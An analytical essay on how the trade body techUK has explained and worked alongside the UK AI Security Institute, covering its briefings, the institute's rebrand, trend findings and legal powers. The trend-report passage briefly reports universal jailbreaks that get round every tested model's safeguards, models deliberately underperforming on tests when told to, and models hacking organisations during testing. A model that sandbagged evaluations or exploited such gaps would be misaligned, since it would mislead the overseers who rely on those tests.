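techUK has mainly explained AISI to its members. Since early 2024 its staff have summarised what AISI plans to do, how it tests models and what it has found. There is much less evidence of the two organisations working together. AISI representatives spoke at a techUK conference in December 2025, and since June 2026 both have had a part in a government programme to professionalise the checking of AI systems.

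### What techUK told its members

Tess Buckley led techUK's AI safety programme in 2024. According to techUK, a main aim of the programme is to understand AISI's ambitions and progress and help members follow them. Staff also try to connect companies with AISI and other British bodies, track standards, and get British industry's views heard at the G7 and AI summits.

Eleven weeks after the Bletchley summit, *The AI Safety Institute's Ambitions and Progress Reports* (Buckley, 2024) described AISI's three functions as testing advanced models, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, regulators, companies and the public. DSIT kept responsibility for policy.

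In February, Buckley (2024) described AISI's tests in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*. In red teaming, experts try to break a model's safeguards. In tests of "human uplift", AISI examines how far a model could help someone who wants to cause real harm. AISI also gives models tools, such as access to a database, and checks what they can do with little supervision.

AISI would choose models based on the risk they seemed to pose to national security and society, and how easily people could access them. A developer could not avoid selection by restricting access or by releasing a model openly. AISI would keep the details of its methods secret to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests, and would publish only part of the results.

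Buckley said in both briefings, and again in May, that AISI does not certify models as safe. Its tests give early warning of possible harm. AISI is not a regulator, and the developer still decides whether to release the model.

This warning was useful to companies that buy AI, which might otherwise have taken "tested by AISI" to mean that the government had approved a product. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that a model has none, because testers have limited time and find only what they look for. Buckley found AISI's efforts "encouraging" but did not discuss whether developers should make the final decision on releasing a model.

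### Companies that AISI does not test

Most techUK members do not build frontier models, so AISI does not test their products or place duties on them. Even so, Buckley (2024) wrote in *Navigating the AI safety landscape* that understanding AISI would be "essential" for many British technology companies to take AI safely from an idea to a commercial product.

That claim was too strong, because in 2024 a company could build a scheduling tool on someone else's model and sell it without knowing that AISI existed. AISI's work helped such companies indirectly. They could use its priorities as a guide to which risks to check for in their own products, as Buckley had pointed out in February. If AISI persuaded a developer to fix a weakness before release, every business using that model benefited, even if nobody there had read about the test. The briefings also saved time for small firms with no policy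 staff.

AISI's evaluations were of little help in choosing a supplier because it kept its methods and many of its results private. A buyer comparing the safety of two models for customer service would have had to look elsewhere.

techUK had a commercial reason to take an interest too. In Buckley's (2024) *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced* AI, she argued that active governance and international cooperation build the trust that leads people to adopt AI. The Commons committee that linked slow adoption to frontier safety in 2026 would reason in much the same way.

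### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the DSIT secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, and AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

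The government also said AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet in the same announcement Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

These statements are easier to reconcile if AISI's tests are considered separately from its remit. Much of the testing had always concerned weapons and cyber-attacks. But the remit announced in 2023 had included bias and misinformation, and Buckley's January briefing listed checking training data for bias among AISI's possible methods. Kyle probably changed AISI's possible future work more than the work its staff were already doing.

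Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that DSIT would handle the work on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance. AI assurance, often done by an outside firm, means measuring, auditing and reporting whether an AI system behaves as it should. Kyle also told the committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so loss of control was still within AISI's scope.

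The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported concern about the decision. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, raised a separate concern about AI in defence. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that AISI might examine the dangers of using frontier models there, where an enemy could exploit their weaknesses or extract sensitive training data. But she feared that "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would lead to such systems being cleared before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

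The government's announcement gave some support to that last concern, because it included an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. The government was therefore seeking help from a company whose products it was also testing. However, a separate unit had negotiated the agreement, and nothing in it shows that AISI tested Anthropic's models less rigorously.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, thought AISI was too narrow under either name. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti, its head of British and European digital policy, said ministers should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. She thought dropping bias from AISI's work made little difference, since the institute had always dealt mainly with extreme risks.

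Bhatti's proposal was close to the case studies and adoption advice that Katherine Holden had asked the government for in 2023. However, turning AISI into an advice centre would have put its rarest skills at risk. It is one of very few organisations that can test whether an unreleased model gives help with biological weapons, and draw on the security services' knowledge to do it. Many organisations, including techUK, can advise businesses on using AI.

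### How techUK took the change

techUK does not appear to have published a statement on the new name. Its programme page now has the title "AI Safety and Security", although the text underneath still describes an "AI Safety program".

At techUK's annual Digital Ethics Summit on 3 December 2025, its deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, praised AISI for keeping up "critical evaluation work on frontier models" in a difficult political year, according to *Unpacking the Digital Ethics Summit 2025* (techUK, 2025). He described the move from safety to security as one of several "semantic shifts", along with that from ethics to assurance, and said ethical foresight had become more important than ever.

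One panel discussed whether changing "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name meant a new focus, and mostly agreed that it did not. Speakers pointed out that cyber-attacks and weapons had always been on the agenda of the international summits. They thought talking about security had a practical advantage, because policymakers find an attack on infrastructure easier to picture than the existential risks they associate with "safety". But they also thought this language could draw attention away from how errors affect people.

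AISI had representatives on the panel, so it helped reach this verdict on itself. They were presumably Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, and Henry de Zoete, one of its two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They said AISI was putting more emphasis on resilience, which means preparing for harm and recovering from it as well as trying to prevent it.

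The panel was probably right that the change was semantic for most of AISI's testing. But the change is hard to call semantic for bias, the one subject the government had expressly told AISI not to focus on. Bias does not appear in techUK's account of the session.

Another speaker, Rumman Chowdhury, whose departure from AISI had been mentioned by Buckley in January 2024, said that whoever defines an evaluation largely defines what counts as success. She thought current tests prioritised technical abilities over effects on society.

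### The Frontier AI Trends Report

Two weeks after the conference, AISI published its first public analysis of trends in its test results. It had tested more than 30 models over two years, most of them general-purpose language models. On the same day, techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarised the findings for members.

As of December 2025, AISI had found that:

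- models matched or surpassed human experts in several areas, and in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* it estimated that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months
- safeguards had improved, but AISI could still get round those of every system it tested with a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests
- models with openly available parameters were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones
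- some models could deliberately do badly in a test when told to, but AISI had not caught any doing so on their own initiative

The most useful finding for a typical techUK member was probably that more capable models did not necessarily have better safeguards, so a company cannot assume that the newest model is the best protected. Protection also varied a great deal between developers and between types of misuse. AISI published combined results to show general trends, so its work still gave companies little help in choosing between models.

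AISI had also studied political persuasion, emotional dependence on chatbots, and the use of AI agents in critical infrastructure. It had evidently continued its research on society after its name changed, though none of these three subjects was bias.

Some of the findings dated quickly. In 2025 models still struggled with realistic cyber-attacks that required success at several stages, and AISI had seen no evidence of harmful spontaneous behaviour. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that by October 2026 frontier models had hacked organisations, including governments, during testing. AISI has since found that two recent open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Small companies can therefore build on better open models, but they may also face better-equipped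 attackers.

techUK's briefing followed AISI's report section by section, with page numbers, and took no position on what the government should do about the results. It continued to produce briefings of this kind in 2026, including techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### The AI Assurance Consortium

techUK and AISI came closer to joint work in June 2026, when the AI Assurance Consortium was launched with DSIT's support. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it. techUK leads its Industry Advisory Group, which represents companies that build, buy and use AI. AISI and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, lead related work on innovation and measurement, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

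In its first year the consortium is due to write a voluntary code of ethics for people who check AI systems, describe the skills they need, and work out what information they require from their clients. Professional certification may follow, probably starting with AI auditors. techUK had done some preparatory work in an April 2025 paper, which found that people who work in responsible AI had unclear roles, no established career paths and no standard training.

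AI assurance matters to far more of techUK's members than AISI's tests do. As techUK observes, most organisations buy AI instead of building it, and investors, insurers and purchasing teams increasingly ask for evidence that a system works properly. Some members could also earn money by providing that evidence. techUK values the British assurance market at over £1 billion in 2024 and thinks it could reach nearly £19 billion by 2035, but only "if the right conditions are created".

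The work on information may run into a difficulty that Florian Ostmann described to the Lords in 2023. An auditor can ask a bank for its records on a chatbot, but the bank cannot hand over information that the model's developer never gave it. A list of what auditors need from clients would make the missing information easier to identify, but obtaining it would require the developer's cooperation or a law.

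Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI should do more to support the whole British assurance industry, partly through Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. They say that other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, and that wider use would reduce costs for new firms. They also suggest that AISI could help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service could then certify those firms. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit and that its technical staff could become overstretched.

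techUK and AISI currently have separate jobs within the same programme. techUK's description contains no evidence that they test models or publish research together, or that techUK influences which models AISI selects.

Members have had one other route to influence AISI's work. techUK held a roundtable on a government call for views about secure infrastructure for AI, as described in its *Member roundtable*. Responses to the call, which invited views from others as well as companies, will inform a research programme led by DSIT, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre.

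### How far techUK's support goes

Explaining AISI and praising its tests requires nothing of techUK's members. New obligations test their support more, and members were wary of them when DSIT proposed a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI in 2024. The draft had 12 principles for protecting AI systems from attack, and DSIT intended it to become the basis of an international standard. The proposal did not concern AISI's powers, but members' replies to it show how they felt about additional security rules.

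techUK's *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024) reported broad support for the principles, but most of the members who contributed saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to apply existing standards first and then look for gaps, as Holden had recommended for regulation in 2023. They pointed out that much of the draft was ordinary software security, and that overlapping codes would particularly burden SMEs.

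Other members doubted that a voluntary code would have "enough teeth" to influence the companies most in need of guidance, and some hoped future regulation would include its principles. techUK's response included both views, so it was more candid about disagreement than techUK's public statements on the summit.

DSIT received 123 responses and went ahead with the code. techUK told members in *Government responds to call for views on the cyber security* that the final version had 13 principles and that the government took it to a European standards body. Several details changed in ways techUK or its members had suggested. The final code used "data custodian" instead of "data controller", which members had complained already had another meaning in data protection law. The title of the principle on threats now mentioned managing risks. There was also a guide to putting the code into practice,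 which members had said the draft lacked.

Other respondents may have asked for the same changes, so techUK cannot take all the credit. But it had also held a workshop where members could give DSIT their comments directly. This is better evidence of joint work than anything from the AISI briefings, though techUK was working with DSIT rather than the institute itself.

techUK does not appear to have said publicly whether AISI should have legal powers. The question has been open since July 2024, when the new Labour government planned a law to put AISI on a "statutory footing", as a minister told UK Parliament. That would give AISI a basis in law, which it lacks as part of a government department. Buckley had called it an "independent evaluator", and it is independent of the companies it tests. It is not independent of ministers, as Kyle demonstrated by changing its name and focus in a speech.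 techUK's members had wanted the central function for AI regulation to be protected from politics, but techUK does not seem to have asked for the same protection for AISI.

A statutory footing would not by itself let AISI demand a model from a developer. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the DSIT minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems where people use them (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Clark was restating the approach techUK had welcomed in 2023, but that approach does not settle who should be able to examine a frontier model before anyone uses it.

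The weakness of AISI's position became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from it until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and by mid-October it was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law would have given developers a reason to resist the American request, whereas AISI could rely only on their goodwill. But the law might not have ended the interruption any sooner, because developers would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

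Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that laws need expert institutions behind them. He drew a comparison with early factory laws, which achieved little until the state appointed inspectors in 1833. AISI, by contrast, has over a hundred technical experts but no legal right to inspect. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and said AISI would have a significant role in shaping technical standards. Those standards may eventually affect many more of techUK's members than a power to test frontier models would.

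techUK has come closest to addressing legal powers in its briefing on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The briefing came out eight months before Narayan announced the amendments Muncaster described, on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents. techUK (2026) welcomed the bill's intent but objected that it left too much detail to later regulations and guidance. The same objection would apply to the new incident rules if the government waited to define a serious incident or to say which companies must report one.

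techUK's members have different interests in giving AISI legal powers. A start-up that builds on an American model would benefit if AISI could insist on examining it first, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to submit to the examination. That may be why techUK has explained AISI's lack of power so carefully without saying whether Parliament should change it.
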